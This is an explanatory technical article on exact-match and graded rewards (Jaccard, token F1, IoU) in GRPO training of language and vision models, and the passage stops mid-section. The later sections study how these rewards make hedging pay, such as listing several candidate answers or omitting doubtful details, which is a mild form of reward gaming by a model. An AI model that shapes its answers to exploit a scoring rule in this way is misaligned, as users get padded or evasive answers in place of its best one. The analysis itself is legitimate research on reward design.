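# Graded and exact-match rewards in training language and vision models: Jaccard overlap, token F1 and intersection-over-union

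## What are exact-match and graded rewards, and how are they computed?

Reinforcement learning against a reference answer trains language and vision models on questions with a stored correct answer, called the reference answer, or the reference box if the question asks where something is in an image. The model attempts each question several times. Each complete attempt, including any reasoning or searching before the final answer, is called a rollout. A short program compares each rollout with the reference and gives it a number, called the reward. The training procedure then makes rollouts with higher rewards more likely.

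An exact-match reward is 1 if the answer equals the reference after some text cleanup, and 0 otherwise. A graded reward can also take values between 0 and 1, depending on how close the answer is to the reference. If the reference is "Alexander Graham Bell" and the model answers "Graham Bell", exact match gives 0, while two common graded scores, Jaccard overlap and token F1, give 0.67 and 0.80. Published experiments have produced conflicting results about which kind of reward trains the better model. Most of them use open models of 0.8 to 14 billion parameters, so their results may not carry over to larger ones.

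Reinforcement learning suits such scores because it needs only the number, whereas ordinary training needs a gradient, which counting the matching words in a finished answer doesn't provide. *AffectGPT-R1* (Lian, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) makes this argument for a model that names the emotions in a video. The usual training loss compares tokens (words or pieces of words), so "sadness" and "madness" count as similar even though they name dissimilar emotions.

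### From a reward to an update

Many of the experiments use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a training method that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematics and that is now common for vision-language models too. For each question the model produces a group of G rollouts with rewards r₁ to r_G. Each rollout then gets an advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

where μ is the group's average reward and σ is the standard deviation of its rewards, a measure of how widely they spread.

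A positive advantage makes the rollout more likely, and a negative one makes it less likely. The size of the advantage determines how much the probability changes, within limits that GRPO places on any single step. Every token in the rollout gets the same advantage, so if the rollout ends in a wrong answer, a well-chosen search query within it becomes less likely too.

Subtracting the mean turns the reward into a comparison. A reward of 0.4 is good news in a group that averages 0.1 and bad news in a group that averages 0.7. The older method, PPO, trained a second network, typically about as large as the model itself, to estimate what reward to expect; in GRPO the group's own average does that job. (If all rollouts in a group earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the question contributes nothing to the update.)

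Dividing by the standard deviation puts all questions on one scale. Multiplying every reward by ten, or adding a constant to all of them, leaves the advantages unchanged. The division also gives extra weight to groups in which nearly all rollouts get the same reward, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes. *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 rollouts per question. Under exact match, a single correct rollout among 63 wrong ones gets an advantage of about 7.9, whereas a correct rollout in a group that is half right gets 1.

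Wan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Design of Reinforcement Learning-Based Deep Research Agents*, consider this a bias of GRPO. But they saw no clear gain when they trained a 7-billion-parameter search agent with a variant that omits the division and also makes a separate correction for length, so the bias may matter less in practice than the arithmetic suggests.

Dividing by the group's standard deviation can also magnify small differences between graded rewards. If four rollouts earn 0.80, 0.80, 0.82 and 0.82, their advantages are −1, −1, 1 and 1. Two wrong and two right answers would get the same advantages under exact match, so the model is trained as strongly on a difference of 0.02 as on the difference between wrong and right.

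### Scoring words

Exact match is simple apart from the tidying, which researchers call normalisation:

$$\text{EM} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the normalised answer equals a normalised reference answer} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The usual normalisation rule comes from *SQuAD* (2016), a large set of reading-comprehension questions whose scoring ignores punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the". *Multi-hop Reasoning via Early Knowledge Alignment* (2025) lists lowercasing, removing punctuation and standardising whitespace, while Wan and colleagues describe only lowercasing and removing punctuation. Two papers that both report "exact match" may therefore use different rules. For example, "The Beatles" matches "Beatles" only if the normaliser drops articles. Wan and colleagues also found that "56,000" scored zero against "56000" even on word overlap, which would not happen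 if the normaliser deleted the comma.

Containment match is looser than exact match. It gives 1 if the reference answer appears anywhere in the model's answer and 0 otherwise. *s3* (2025), which describes a method for training search agents, gives an example where the reference is "Einstein" and the model writes "Albert Einstein was the scientist who developed the theory of relativity". Exact match scores this answer 0, while containment match scores it 1. An answer of "Graham Bell" still scores 0 against the reference "Alexander Graham Bell", because the answer does not contain the full reference.

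The graded scores count shared words. Let X be the set of words in the answer and Y the set of words in the reference. The Jaccard index is the number of words the two have in common divided by the number of different words in both together:

$$J = \frac{|X \cap Y|}{|X \cup Y|}$$

Token F1 starts from precision, the share of the answer's words that are in the reference, and recall, the share of the reference's words that are in the answer. It is the harmonic mean of the two, which simplifies to a ratio of counts:

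$$P = \frac{|X \cap Y|}{|X|}, \qquad R = \frac{|X \cap Y|}{|Y|}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R} = \frac{2\,|X \cap Y|}{|X| + |Y|}$$

For "Graham Bell", the overlap is two words and the union is three, so J is 2/3, or 0.67. Precision is 1 because both words are right, recall is 2/3, and F1 is 4/5, or 0.80.

When a question has several reference answers, the program scores the rollout against each and keeps the highest score, as *PiCA* (2026) states. Wan and colleagues reproduce a trivia question that asks where Henry VIII was born and accepts both "Greenwich Palace" and "Palace of Placentia". The answer "Greenwich Palace" scores 1 against the first and 0.40 against the second, so the reward is 1.

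F1 also depends on how repeated words are counted. *PiCA* and Wan and colleagues define F1 on sets, in which a repeated word counts once. *SQuAD* uses bags of words, in which repeats count separately. With the reference "New York", the answer "New York New York" scores 1 on sets and 0.67 on bags, because only the bag version penalizes the repetition.

The table applies all four scores to five answers. It assumes a normaliser that drops articles.

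| Reference | Answer | Exact match | Containment | Jaccard | Token F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alexander Graham Bell | Graham Bell | 0 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| Einstein | Albert Einstein was the scientist who developed the theory of relativity | 0 | 1 | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| monsoon trough | movement of the monsoon trough | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 4 July 1776 | 5 July 1776 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Grant defeated Lee | Lee defeated Grant | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

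The monsoon and date rows both get a Jaccard index of 0.50 and an F1 of 0.67, because in each row the answer and the reference share two of their four distinct words. But the date is wrong, while *SQuAD* gives the monsoon pair as a typical mismatch between two people who agree on the answer but differ over how much of the phrase to include. Word overlap measures how much of the text agrees and can't give more weight to the word that determines whether the answer is correct. Errors like the date occur in practice. When Wan and colleagues compared F1 with a language-model judge's verdicts on 1,176 answers, they found that "June 16, 1909" scored 0.67 against "June 16, 1911", as did "Laurel McGraw Wagner" against "Lauren McGraw Wagner".

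The last row shows that these scores also ignore word order. Bendre, Gupta and colleagues (2026) faced this problem in *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs*, where they used the Jaccard index to measure the similarity of two generated texts, not as a reward. To address it, they repeated the comparison on pairs of neighbouring words. They also repeated it on content words alone, because words like "of" and "was" inflate the overlap.

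Partial credit also depends on the reference having more than one part. If the reference is a single word, an answer that lacks it earns 0 under every rule in the table, even if the answer is close in meaning. An answer of n different words that includes it earns an F1 of 2/(n+1). For one-word names and bare numbers, token F1 therefore checks whether the answer contains the reference and gives longer answers a lower score.

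### How Jaccard and F1 differ

The two graded scores are closer relatives than their formulas suggest. Write I for the size of the intersection and U for the size of the union. The sizes of the two sets add up to U + I, because the shared words count twice, so

$$F_1 = \frac{2I}{U + I} = \frac{2J}{1 + J}$$

Set-based F1 rises whenever the Jaccard index rises, so both rank any two answers to the same question in the same order when there is one reference. F1 gives every partly right answer a higher reward than Jaccard does. The gap is largest, about 0.17, at a Jaccard index of 0.41.

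This leniency can change the GRPO update. Suppose the three rollouts in a group answer "Alexander Graham Bell", "Graham Bell" and "Thomas Edison". Their advantages are as follows.

| Rollout | Exact match | Jaccard | Token F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alexander Graham Bell | +1.41 | +1.07 | +0.93 |
| Graham Bell | −0.71 | +0.27 | +0.46 |
| Thomas Edison | −0.71 | −1.34 | −1.39 |

Exact match pushes the model away from "Graham Bell" as strongly as from "Thomas Edison". Both graded rewards push it towards "Graham Bell", F1 nearly twice as strongly as Jaccard. Compared with exact match, they also push it away from "Thomas Edison" more strongly and towards the full name less strongly. The direction of the push depends on the rest of the group. If the other two rollouts had both given the full name, "Graham Bell" would score below the average under all three rules, and all three would push the model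 away from it.

The reward curves of two training runs are therefore not comparable if the runs use different reward rules. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents*, Jayadas, Plaat and colleagues (2026) trained a 0.8-billion-parameter model separately under several rewards. Early in one set of runs, the models gave exactly matching answers 4.5 to 4.8% of the time, but the average reward was 0.045 under exact match and 0.072 under token F1.

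### Scoring boxes

Locating in an image the thing that a text describes goes by the name of grounding. The model usually answers with a rectangle, given as the coordinates of two opposite corners. Exact match is of little use here, because a box that is one pixel off would count as wrong. The standard graded score is intersection-over-union (IoU), which is the Jaccard index with areas in place of word counts:

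$$\text{IoU} = \frac{\text{area of overlap}}{\text{area of box 1} + \text{area of box 2} - \text{area of overlap}}$$

If a reference box measures 100 by 100 pixels and a predicted box of the same size sits 20 pixels too far to the right, the overlap is 80 by 100, or 8,000 square pixels. The union is 10,000 + 10,000 − 8,000 = 12,000, and dividing the overlap by the union gives an IoU of 0.67. If the shift is 50 pixels, the overlap is 5,000, the union is 15,000 and the IoU is 0.33. At 100 pixels the boxes only touch, and the IoU is 0. It stays at 0 for any larger shift, so a near miss gets the same reward as a box in the opposite corner of the image. A variant called generalised IoU still scores the two differently.

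IoU falls quickly as the predicted box moves away from the correct position. On the 100-pixel box, an error of 20 pixels both sideways and downwards lowers it to 0.47. The same error matters more on a smaller box. A sideways error of 20 pixels lowers the score by a third on the 100-pixel box and by two thirds on a box of 40 by 40 pixels.

A pass-mark reward turns any graded score back into a yes or no:

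$$r = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the graded score exceeds a threshold } \delta \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

For boxes, the threshold δ is usually 0.5. The prediction that is 20 pixels off earns 1, and those that are 50 and 100 pixels off both earn 0. If the boxes are the same size, a prediction can be off sideways by just under a third of the width and still earn 1. An improvement changes the reward only if it moves the prediction across the threshold.

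A threshold can also turn a graded text score into a pass-or-fail reward. *Reinforced Curriculum Pre-Alignment for Domain-Adaptive VLMs* (2026) combines three scores for a short answer (similarity of meaning, absence of contradiction with the reference, and F1 over the names it mentions) and gives a reward of +1 if the combined score passes a threshold and −1 otherwise. If this is the whole reward, using −1 instead of 0 for failure makes no difference under GRPO, because subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives the same advantages either way.

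### Evaluation measures first

These scores were devised for purposes other than training. Grove Karl Gilbert used the ratio behind the Jaccard index in 1884 to check predictions, and Paul Jaccard arrived at it independently as a "coefficient of community". Set-based F1 is the same quantity as a coefficient that Lee Raymond Dice and Thorvald Sørensen published in the 1940s. *SQuAD* reported both exact match and token F1 to grade reading-comprehension systems. People scored 77.0% on exact match and 86.8% on F1, and the difference arose mostly because they included or left out inessential words. The IoU threshold of 0.5 comes from object-detection contests, which needed a rule for when a predicted box counted as a hit.

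Researchers later adopted these overlap measures as rewards. *GROOT* (2022) adapted the Jaccard index into a reward for models that mark labelled spans in a text, with an extra deduction for each wrongly marked span. By 2025, Song, Jiang and colleagues had used token F1 as the answer reward to train search agents of 7 and 8 billion parameters in *R1-Searcher*, and Lian and colleagues had listed IoU between predicted and reference boxes among the familiar rule-based rewards.

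F1's flaws are more serious in training than in evaluation. In an evaluation, a wrong date that scores 0.67 slightly shifts an average over thousands of questions. In training, the same 0.67 enters the update for that question, and if the other rollouts in the group did worse, the model becomes more likely to give the wrong date. Song and colleagues judged the finished agents by containment match and another language model's verdict rather than relying on F1.

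## Why can an exact-match reward stop a model from learning?

Under exact match, GRPO can learn from a question only if some rollouts are right and others are wrong, because equal rewards make every advantage 0. Strictly, the formula then gives 0 divided by 0, which Su, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Crossing the Reward Bridge*, set to 0 because such questions are too hard or too easy for the current model. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) derives the update with the group mean alone, without dividing by the standard deviation, and equal rewards still make every advantage 0.

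*MulFeRL* (2026) works out the update for a mixed group. If m rollouts succeed and n fail, out of G in total, GRPO moves the model towards the average success and away from the average failure, with a strength of

$$\frac{mn}{G^2\,\sigma} = \frac{\sqrt{mn}}{G}$$

where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards, which for zeros and ones equals √(mn)/G. The strength is 0.50 when half the rollouts succeed, 0.33 when one in eight does, and 0 when m or n is 0.

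Exact match also discards information in mixed groups, because all the failures get the same negative advantage (*Learning from Failures*, 2026).

### How often a group is mixed

Suppose each rollout answers a question correctly with probability p, independently of the others. All G rollouts fail with probability (1−p)^G and all succeed with probability p^G, so

$$P(\text{mixed}) = 1 - (1-p)^G - p^G$$

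| Chance that one rollout is right | G = 8 | G = 16 | G = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 1.6% | 6.2% |
| 1% | 7.7% | 14.9% | 47.4% |
| 5% | 34% | 56% | 96% |
| 20% | 83% | 97% | over 99% |
| 50% | 99% | over 99% | over 99% |

At p = 1% and eight rollouts, about 92% of groups contribute nothing. The formula is symmetric, so a question the model gets right 95% of the time produces a mixed group as rarely as one it gets right 5% of the time. The small search agents of Jayadas and colleagues began near 5%.

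The probability p is defined for each question and can differ from the model's average accuracy. A model with 50% average accuracy might always solve half the questions and never solve the other half, in which case no group would contain both correct and incorrect answers.

*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes a similar case, in which a 32-billion-parameter model was training on competition mathematics with a right-or-wrong reward and eight rollouts per question. In about 70% of the steps, both the reward and the loss were exactly 0, and Verma nearly stopped the run. In the remaining steps, the average reward was 0.48. If all the questions had been equally hard, that average could not have been much above 0.15, so the model was probably failing most questions almost every time and learning from others that it solved fairly often.

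Another of Verma's runs had no such questions. The task was far beyond the model, and the reward stayed at 0.000 for 156 steps. These are one practitioner's accounts of individual runs, but both outcomes are what we would expect from the arithmetic.

You can't tell from the average reward alone whether a run has this problem. A flat curve may mean that the model has learned what it can from the task, or that rewards within each group have become equal while many questions remain unsolved. Verma recommends logging the share of groups in which all rewards are equal, split into all-right and all-wrong groups. A high share of all-wrong groups doesn't prove that the reward is the cause. On Countdown, a number puzzle, a 256-token limit cut off all of Verma's rollouts before the answer. Raising the limit to 1,024 reduced truncation to about 3%, and the model began to learn.

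### How graded rewards restore the signal

A graded reward can give different wrong answers different scores. Suppose four rollouts answer a question whose reference answer is "Alexander Graham Bell", and none matches it exactly.

| Rollout | Exact match | Advantage | Token F1 | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graham Bell | 0 | 0 | 0.80 | +1.39 |
| Bell | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | +0.51 |
| Thomas Edison | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.95 |
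| Elisha Gray | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.95 |

Exact match produces no update here, while token F1 moves the model towards the right person. But F1 helps only if some rollout shares a word with the reference. If all four had named other inventors, all four would have scored zero on F1 too. Likewise, IoU can't rank boxes that all miss the target completely.

Dong, Sahin and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Reasoning through Tool-supervised Reinforcement Learning*, compared the two kinds of reward on a task with very few early successes. They trained a 7-billion-parameter vision-language model to use image tools, among them one that marks points on a chart, and sampled 16 rollouts per question. One version of the reward gave credit only to marks within 10 pixels of the target. The other fell steadily with distance:

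$$s = \max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{d}{T}\right)$$

Here d is the distance to the target, and the tolerance T for points is a quarter of the image's diagonal. On a chart of 512 by 512 pixels, T is 181 pixels, so a mark 50 pixels off scores 0.72 under the graded rule and 0 under the strict one. A randomly placed mark has about a 0.1% chance of landing within 10 pixels of a target in the middle of the chart, and a 39% chance of landing within 181 pixels.

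The model used the point-marking tool 0.23 times per sample under the 0/1 reward and 0.643 times under the distance-based reward. Dong and colleagues conclude that the 0/1 reward was too sparse for the model to discover how to draw usefully.

That explanation fits the arithmetic, but the graded reward was also far more lenient, so a 0/1 reward with a tolerance of 100 pixels might have helped too. The benefit for the final task was much smaller than the change in tool use. Accuracy on ChartQA-Pro, a set of questions about charts, rose from 37.9% to 39.1%, and the paper doesn't report how much that figure varies between runs.

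### Right answers in other words

Exact match also rejects correct answers that are written differently from the reference. In Verma's example, a text comparison marks "1/2" wrong because the reference answer is "0.5". Such false negatives make mixed groups rarer. If a model is right 5% of the time and the checker rejects 30% of its correct answers, the observed success rate is 3.5%, and the chance of a mixed group of eight falls from 34% to 25%.

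Rejecting correct answers can do more damage once the model answers well. If all eight rollouts are right but the checker rejects one for its wording, that rollout gets an advantage of −2.65 and the other seven get +0.38 each. The model then learns to copy the reference's phrasing.

How often exact match rejects a correct answer depends on the questions. In *SQuAD*, at most 23% of people's answers were correct but failed the exact match. Among the exam questions Su and colleagues examined, only 60.3% of the mathematics problems had a single numerical answer that a rule could verify. Across a wider range of subjects, the share was 45.4%. These last two figures measure how often a simple rule is suitable, not how often it gives the wrong result, but they suggest that the problem extends well beyond a few unusually worded answers.

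Su and colleagues also compared containment match with a 7-billion-parameter language model trained to judge answers. Both checkers gave rewards of 0 or 1. On the multi-subject questions, the model trained with containment match scored 26.2% after 20,000 training examples and 16.9% after 100,000. With the language-model judge, the score rose from 30.8% to 35.0%. So a better checker helped a great deal without any partial credit. False negatives may not explain the whole gap, because containment match also accepts wrong answers that include the reference. The 72-billion-parameter model that graded the final results had also supplied the judge's training labels, which may have favoured the judge.

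Partial credit does not reliably prevent false negatives from being penalized. If seven rollouts in a group answer "Alexander Graham Bell" and one answers "Graham Bell", token F1 gives the short answer 0.80 instead of 0, but after division by the group's standard deviation, its advantage is −2.65, the same as under exact match. Partial credit protects a rephrased answer only if the group also contains worse ones. Word overlap also lowers the score of a correct answer that is much longer or shorter than its reference. Su and colleagues suspect that this is why Jaccard overlap trained worse models than containment match in their experiments.

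### Small differences become large advantages

The same division magnifies small differences between boxes that are already accurate. IoUs of 0.90, 0.91, 0.91 and 0.92 become advantages of −1.41, 0, 0 and +1.41. On a box 100 pixels wide, the worst prediction might be 5.3 pixels too far to one side and the best 4.2. Two people drawing the reference box by hand could easily differ by more than that 1.1-pixel gap, so part of what the model learns may be noise in the reference.

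A pass mark of 0.5 would give all four boxes a reward of 1, so the group would contribute nothing to the update. That avoids the noise, but it also stops training the model to improve from 0.90 to 0.95. The magnification is useful if the application needs that precision and the reference boxes are accurate enough to support it.

*Learn from the Gap* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduces FastRL, which speeds up GRPO by sorting rollouts into sets with equal advantages and removing near-duplicates from each set. Under IoU rewards, almost every rollout has a different advantage, which leaves few sets to prune. FastRL therefore treats advantages that differ by less than 0.0001 as equal.

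This tolerance doesn't undo the magnification. FastRL uses it only to choose which rollouts to drop, and in the example above it would treat boxes as equal only if their IoUs differed by less than a millionth. A 9-billion-parameter model trained with ordinary GRPO and a reward that included IoU still reached a mean IoU of 89.0% on English grounding examples, compared with 89.2% with FastRL. A model can evidently reach high accuracy despite the magnified differences, though neither run shows whether it would have done better without them.

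### Wrong answers can get positive advantages

Suppose the reference is "4 July 1776", three rollouts share no word with it, and the fourth answers "5 July 1776". Their F1 rewards are 0, 0, 0 and 0.67. The fourth rollout gets an advantage of +1.73, the same as a correct answer would have got in its place. A reward of 0.01 would also have produced +1.73, because the size of the partial credit doesn't matter when the other rewards are all zero. Once correct answers appear, the wrong date still has a positive advantage as long as the group's average reward is below 0.67.

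Garg, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *CoRPO*, consider this a basic flaw in combining graded rewards with a group average. GRPO reinforces a failed rollout whenever it is less bad than the average, which is common early in training and on hard tasks. They replace the average with

$$b = \max(R_{\text{min}},\; \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G))$$

where R_min is the lowest reward that counts as correct. With R_min = 1, and leaving out the division by the standard deviation, the four rollouts in the date example get −1, −1, −1 and −0.33. The near miss loses less probability than the others, but the update no longer favours it outright.

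Garg and colleagues tested this on 8-billion-parameter models that rate solutions to coding and mathematics problems. Models trained this way on one subject did better on the other than models trained with GRPO. Researchers who train models to click on screens have tried a related rule, which removes positive advantages from clicks that miss.

The rule requires a reward level that separates right answers from wrong ones. Word overlap doesn't provide one, since the wrong answer "Lee defeated Grant" gets a higher F1 than the correct answer "Graham Bell". Bounding boxes have a more natural cutoff, such as an IoU of 0.5.

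Reinforcing failures also may not always be a mistake, since this is how a graded reward gets learning started. In the drawing experiment, a mark 50 pixels from its target was a failure under the strict rule, and the graded reward helped because it could favour such marks over worse ones. Whether this works depends on whether better failures lead towards success. Moving a mark from 50 pixels away to 30 makes a later hit more likely, but writing "5 July" more often probably doesn't make "4 July" more likely, unless the same rollout also contains a useful search or line of reasoning.

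*GDEPO* (2026) proves that a correct rollout can also get a negative advantage when the total reward adds other components to correctness. This can happen if wrong rollouts score high enough on the other components to lift the average reward above the correct rollout's reward.

### Remedies that keep the reward binary

A better checker solves part of the problem. Verma asks the model to put its answer in a fixed place and compares numbers by value, so that "1/2" matches "0.5". This removes one source of false negatives, but the reward is still either 0 or 1, and answers that are actually wrong still earn 0.

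Larger groups are more likely to include a rare success. At p = 1%, going from 8 to 64 rollouts raises the chance of a mixed group from 7.7% to 47%, but takes eight times as much generation compute. Splitting the same 64 rollouts across eight equally hard questions would produce 0.62 mixed groups on average, compared with 0.47 from a single group of 64. Larger groups therefore make most sense when suitable questions are scarce.

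DAPO, a variant of GRPO from 2025, discards uniform groups and samples more questions until the batch is full of mixed ones. Every group then contributes to the update, but generating the discarded rollouts still takes computing time. With eight rollouts per group, getting one mixed group takes an average of about 3 groups at p = 5% and about 13 groups, or more than 100 rollouts, at p = 1%. The model still learns nothing from questions it never solves.

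The effect can be small if the model already solves many of the questions. Yang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter vision-language model on geometry problems with DAPO and with GRPO. Training took 28.1 hours with DAPO and 29.7 hours with GRPO, and accuracy on held-out problems was nearly the same (53.6% and 53.7%). But they ran each method only once and don't state whether their DAPO runs discarded uniform groups.

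Easier questions raise p directly. Verma fixed the run with 156 empty steps by starting with an easier task and then increasing the difficulty. The same book recommends checking before training that early groups contain both successes and failures, and setting a stopping rule in advance. Starting with easier questions takes less compute than generating hundreds of failures, but someone has to find questions of graduated difficulty and replace them as they become too easy. The approach also helps only if what the model learns carries over to the hard questions.

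Dr. GRPO instead addresses the magnified differences by removing the division by the standard deviation. This variant brought Wan and colleagues' search agent no clear gain.

| Rewards in the group | Advantages with the division | Advantages without it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90, 0.91, 0.91, 0.92 | −1.41, 0, 0, +1.41 | −0.01, 0, 0, +0.01 |
| 0, 0, 0, 0.67 | −0.58, −0.58, −0.58, +1.73 | −0.17, −0.17, −0.17, +0.50 |
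| 0, 0, 0, 1 | −0.58, −0.58, −0.58, +1.73 | −0.25, −0.25, −0.25, +0.75 |
| 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |

Without the division, near-identical boxes hardly affect the model, and a partly right answer counts for less than a fully right one. But the wrong date still gets a positive advantage, and the group with only wrong answers still produces no update.

Dr. GRPO also gives less weight to hard questions because it doesn't divide by the standard deviation of the rewards. Under a binary reward, with m successes and n failures in G attempts, this changes the strength of the update from √(mn)/G to mn/G². A question that the model solves once in eight attempts then gets 44% of the weight of one that it solves half the time, down from 66%. For one success in 64 attempts, the figure drops from 25% to 6%, so the rare successes that larger groups are meant to find would have much less influence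 on the model.

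## What answer does each reward make it best to give?

The reward rule also determines which answer a model should give when it is unsure. Training should favour the answer with the highest expected reward, which is the average reward over the references that might be correct, weighted by their probabilities. If the model is certain, the rules mostly favour the same answer, since the reference itself scores 1 under all of them, but otherwise they can favour quite different answers. The worked examples below are calculated from the definitions, not from experiments.

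### Two possible answers

Suppose the answer to a question is a city and, given the model's information, the reference answer is "Lisbon" with probability 0.6 or "Porto" with probability 0.4. The model can answer with one city or both.

| Answer | Exact match | Jaccard | Token F1 | Containment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lisbon | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Porto | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Lisbon Porto | 0 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 1.00 |

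Under F1, the two-city answer scores 0.67 whichever city is right, so it beats "Lisbon" alone when the probability of Lisbon is below 2/3. Under Jaccard it scores 0.50, which is never more than the expected score from naming only the likelier city. Containment match has no penalty for length, so the best answer lists every city the model considers possible.

The "or" in "Lisbon or Porto" counts as a third word and lowers the answer's F1 to 0.50, less than "Lisbon" alone earns. A model that hedges under F1 therefore scores higher if it leaves out the "or".

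Under Jaccard, hedging between two candidate answers by combining them never scores higher on average than giving the likelier one, however long they are and whether or not they share words. With three candidates, hedging can score higher. If the reference is "red green", "red blue" or "green blue" with equal probability, writing all three colours scores 0.67, while writing any one of the pairs scores 0.56 on average.

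### Longer lists and missing details

Researchers worked out much of this theory for classifiers that may return several labels. Mortier, Wydmuch and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient Set-Valued Prediction in Multi-Class Classification*, consider a question with one right label and a classifier that returns s labels. The classifier earns g(s) if the right label is among them and 0 otherwise. For one-word answers, the rules in the table correspond to

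$$g_{\text{Jaccard}}(s) = \frac{1}{s}, \qquad g_{F_1}(s) = \frac{2}{1+s}, \qquad g_{\text{containment}}(s) = 1$$

The expected reward is g(s) times the total probability of the listed labels. The best list of length s therefore contains the s most probable labels, and only the length remains to be chosen.

Mortier and colleagues prove that a single label is always among the best answers under 1/s, which they consider a defect. If ten diseases each have a probability of 0.1, a doctor would rather see all ten than one picked at random, but both answers earn 0.1 on average. Under F1, the full list earns 0.18. This property of Jaccard looks more like an advantage when a question asks for one city.

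For F1 there is a simple stopping rule, which Waegeman, Dembczyński and colleagues (2013), in *On the Bayes-optimality of F-measure Maximizers*, include in their survey of methods. Rank the candidates by probability, p₁ ≥ p₂ ≥ …, and list the first k, where k is the smallest number for which

$$p_1 + \dots + p_k \;\ge\; (1+k)\,p_{k+1}$$

For k = 1, this means stopping after the first candidate if it is at least twice as likely as the second. Lisbon is less than twice as likely as Porto, so the best answer also includes Porto.

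Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, give a closely related rule for well-calibrated probabilities, which is to include an item if its probability exceeds half the best achievable F1. In the city example the best F1 is 0.67, so the threshold is 0.33, and Porto's probability is above it. A classifier with no information about which items are positive maximizes F1 by marking every item positive. Lipton and colleagues point out that this is usually undesirable because few items are actually positive.

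The same threshold can also make it best to leave out a doubtful detail. If a model knows that an event happened in July 1776 but is unsure of the day, the answer "July 1776" scores an F1 of 0.80 against any full date in that month. Adding a day raises the expected F1 only if that day has a probability above 0.40, half of 0.80. Under Jaccard, the cutoff is 0.33. Under exact match, "July 1776" scores zero, so the model should name a day even if it has almost no idea which one is right. F1 therefore rewards both adding plausible candidates and dropping doubtful details.

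Exact match always favours the single most probable complete answer. Waegeman and colleagues deliberately looked for extreme cases where this answer does poorly by F1. They show that with ten possible labels, its expected F1 can be 0.87 below the best achievable, and that the worst-case gap approaches 1 as the number of labels grows. They describe finding the best answer for the Jaccard index as harder than for F1, and say it is commonly believed to be intractable unless the labels are independent.

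Reinforcement learning avoids that calculation by scoring sampled answers and moving the model towards the better ones, but it isn't guaranteed to reach the best one. It also trains the hedging into the model. *Optimizing F-measure* (2012) analyses a two-step alternative, which first estimates the probabilities and then picks the prediction with the highest expected score. Switching to a different score later means changing only the second step and keeping the trained model.

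If a list of answers would be useful, a model can be trained explicitly to give one. Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model to give a fixed number of different candidates and rewarded it for each correct one. When only one answer is right, this reward is close to containment match with a cap on list length. They tested the model on questions with some of the necessary evidence removed. Its list included the right answer 27% of the time, compared with 23% for a model trained on single answers and then prompted to list several. Its first candidate was right 19% of the time, the same as for a model trained and prompted to give one answer.

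In medical diagnosis, the model trained to list three diagnoses got an average of 0.79 of them right, compared with 0.67 for the single-answer model given the list prompt. But its first diagnosis was right only 42% of the time, compared with 50% for the model trained and prompted to give one diagnosis. Training a model to list several answers may therefore make its first answer less accurate, even when listing is intended.

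### Two possible boxes

A vision model can be unsure between two boxes in the same way. Suppose the reference is one of two equally likely boxes, both 100 by 100 pixels, with one 50 pixels to the right of the other. The model can choose one, draw a box of the same size midway between them, or draw a 150 by 100 pixel box that covers both.

| Prediction | Expected IoU | Expected reward with a 0.5 pass mark |
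|---|---|---|
| One of the two boxes | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| Box midway | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| Box covering both | 0.67 | 1.00 |

Choosing one box earns an IoU of 1 half the time and 0.33 the other half, an average of 0.67. The midway box is 25 pixels from both and has an IoU of 0.60 with each. Choosing one box is therefore best when the reward is IoU, but the midway box is best under the pass mark because it always passes.

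Under IoU, the covering box ties with choosing one reference only because the two references are equally likely. If one is likelier, choosing it is better, as with words under Jaccard. Under the pass mark, this difference in likelihood does not make choosing one better.

The best prediction also depends on how far apart the boxes are. Suppose two boxes of the same size are equally likely to be the reference, and one is shifted sideways from the other. The midway box never has the highest expected IoU. Under the pass mark, it beats choosing one of the two boxes if the shift is between a third and two thirds of the box width. The covering box beats choosing one if the shift is between a third of the width and the full width. If the shift is less than a third, all three predictions pass for both references, so they earn the same reward.

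IoU doesn't always penalize the middle, however. If a third box halfway between the other two is equally likely to be the reference, choosing it earns an expected 0.73, compared with 0.64 for an outer box. The middle is a good answer under IoU here because the object may really be there. (Duplicate boxes are a different way to hedge, open to models that must find many objects.)

Finding the best prediction under IoU is hard when there are many possible references. Nowozin (2014), in *Optimal Decisions from Probabilistic Models*, studied this problem for image segmentation, where the prediction is a set of pixels instead of a box. He argues that the difficulty leads people to use simpler scores and make poor decisions as a result.

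*Optimizing Expected Intersection Over Union* (2015) describes two ways around the difficulty. One considers only a limited number of candidate segmentations. The other divides the expected intersection by the expected union, which is easier to compute than the expected ratio but can give a different answer. In the two-box example, it gives 0.60 for both the midway box and either of the two original boxes, so it doesn't show that choosing one of the originals is better. A training reward based on IoU doesn't need this shortcut, because the program scores each prediction against one known reference.

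### GRPO may not follow the expected payment

The analysis so far assumes that training maximises average reward, which can fail under GRPO because it divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose a model is trained on many questions like the city example and can't tell them apart. In each group, half the rollouts answer "Lisbon" and half answer "Lisbon Porto". All rollouts in a group share one reference, so the F1 rewards and the advantages of "Lisbon" are as follows.

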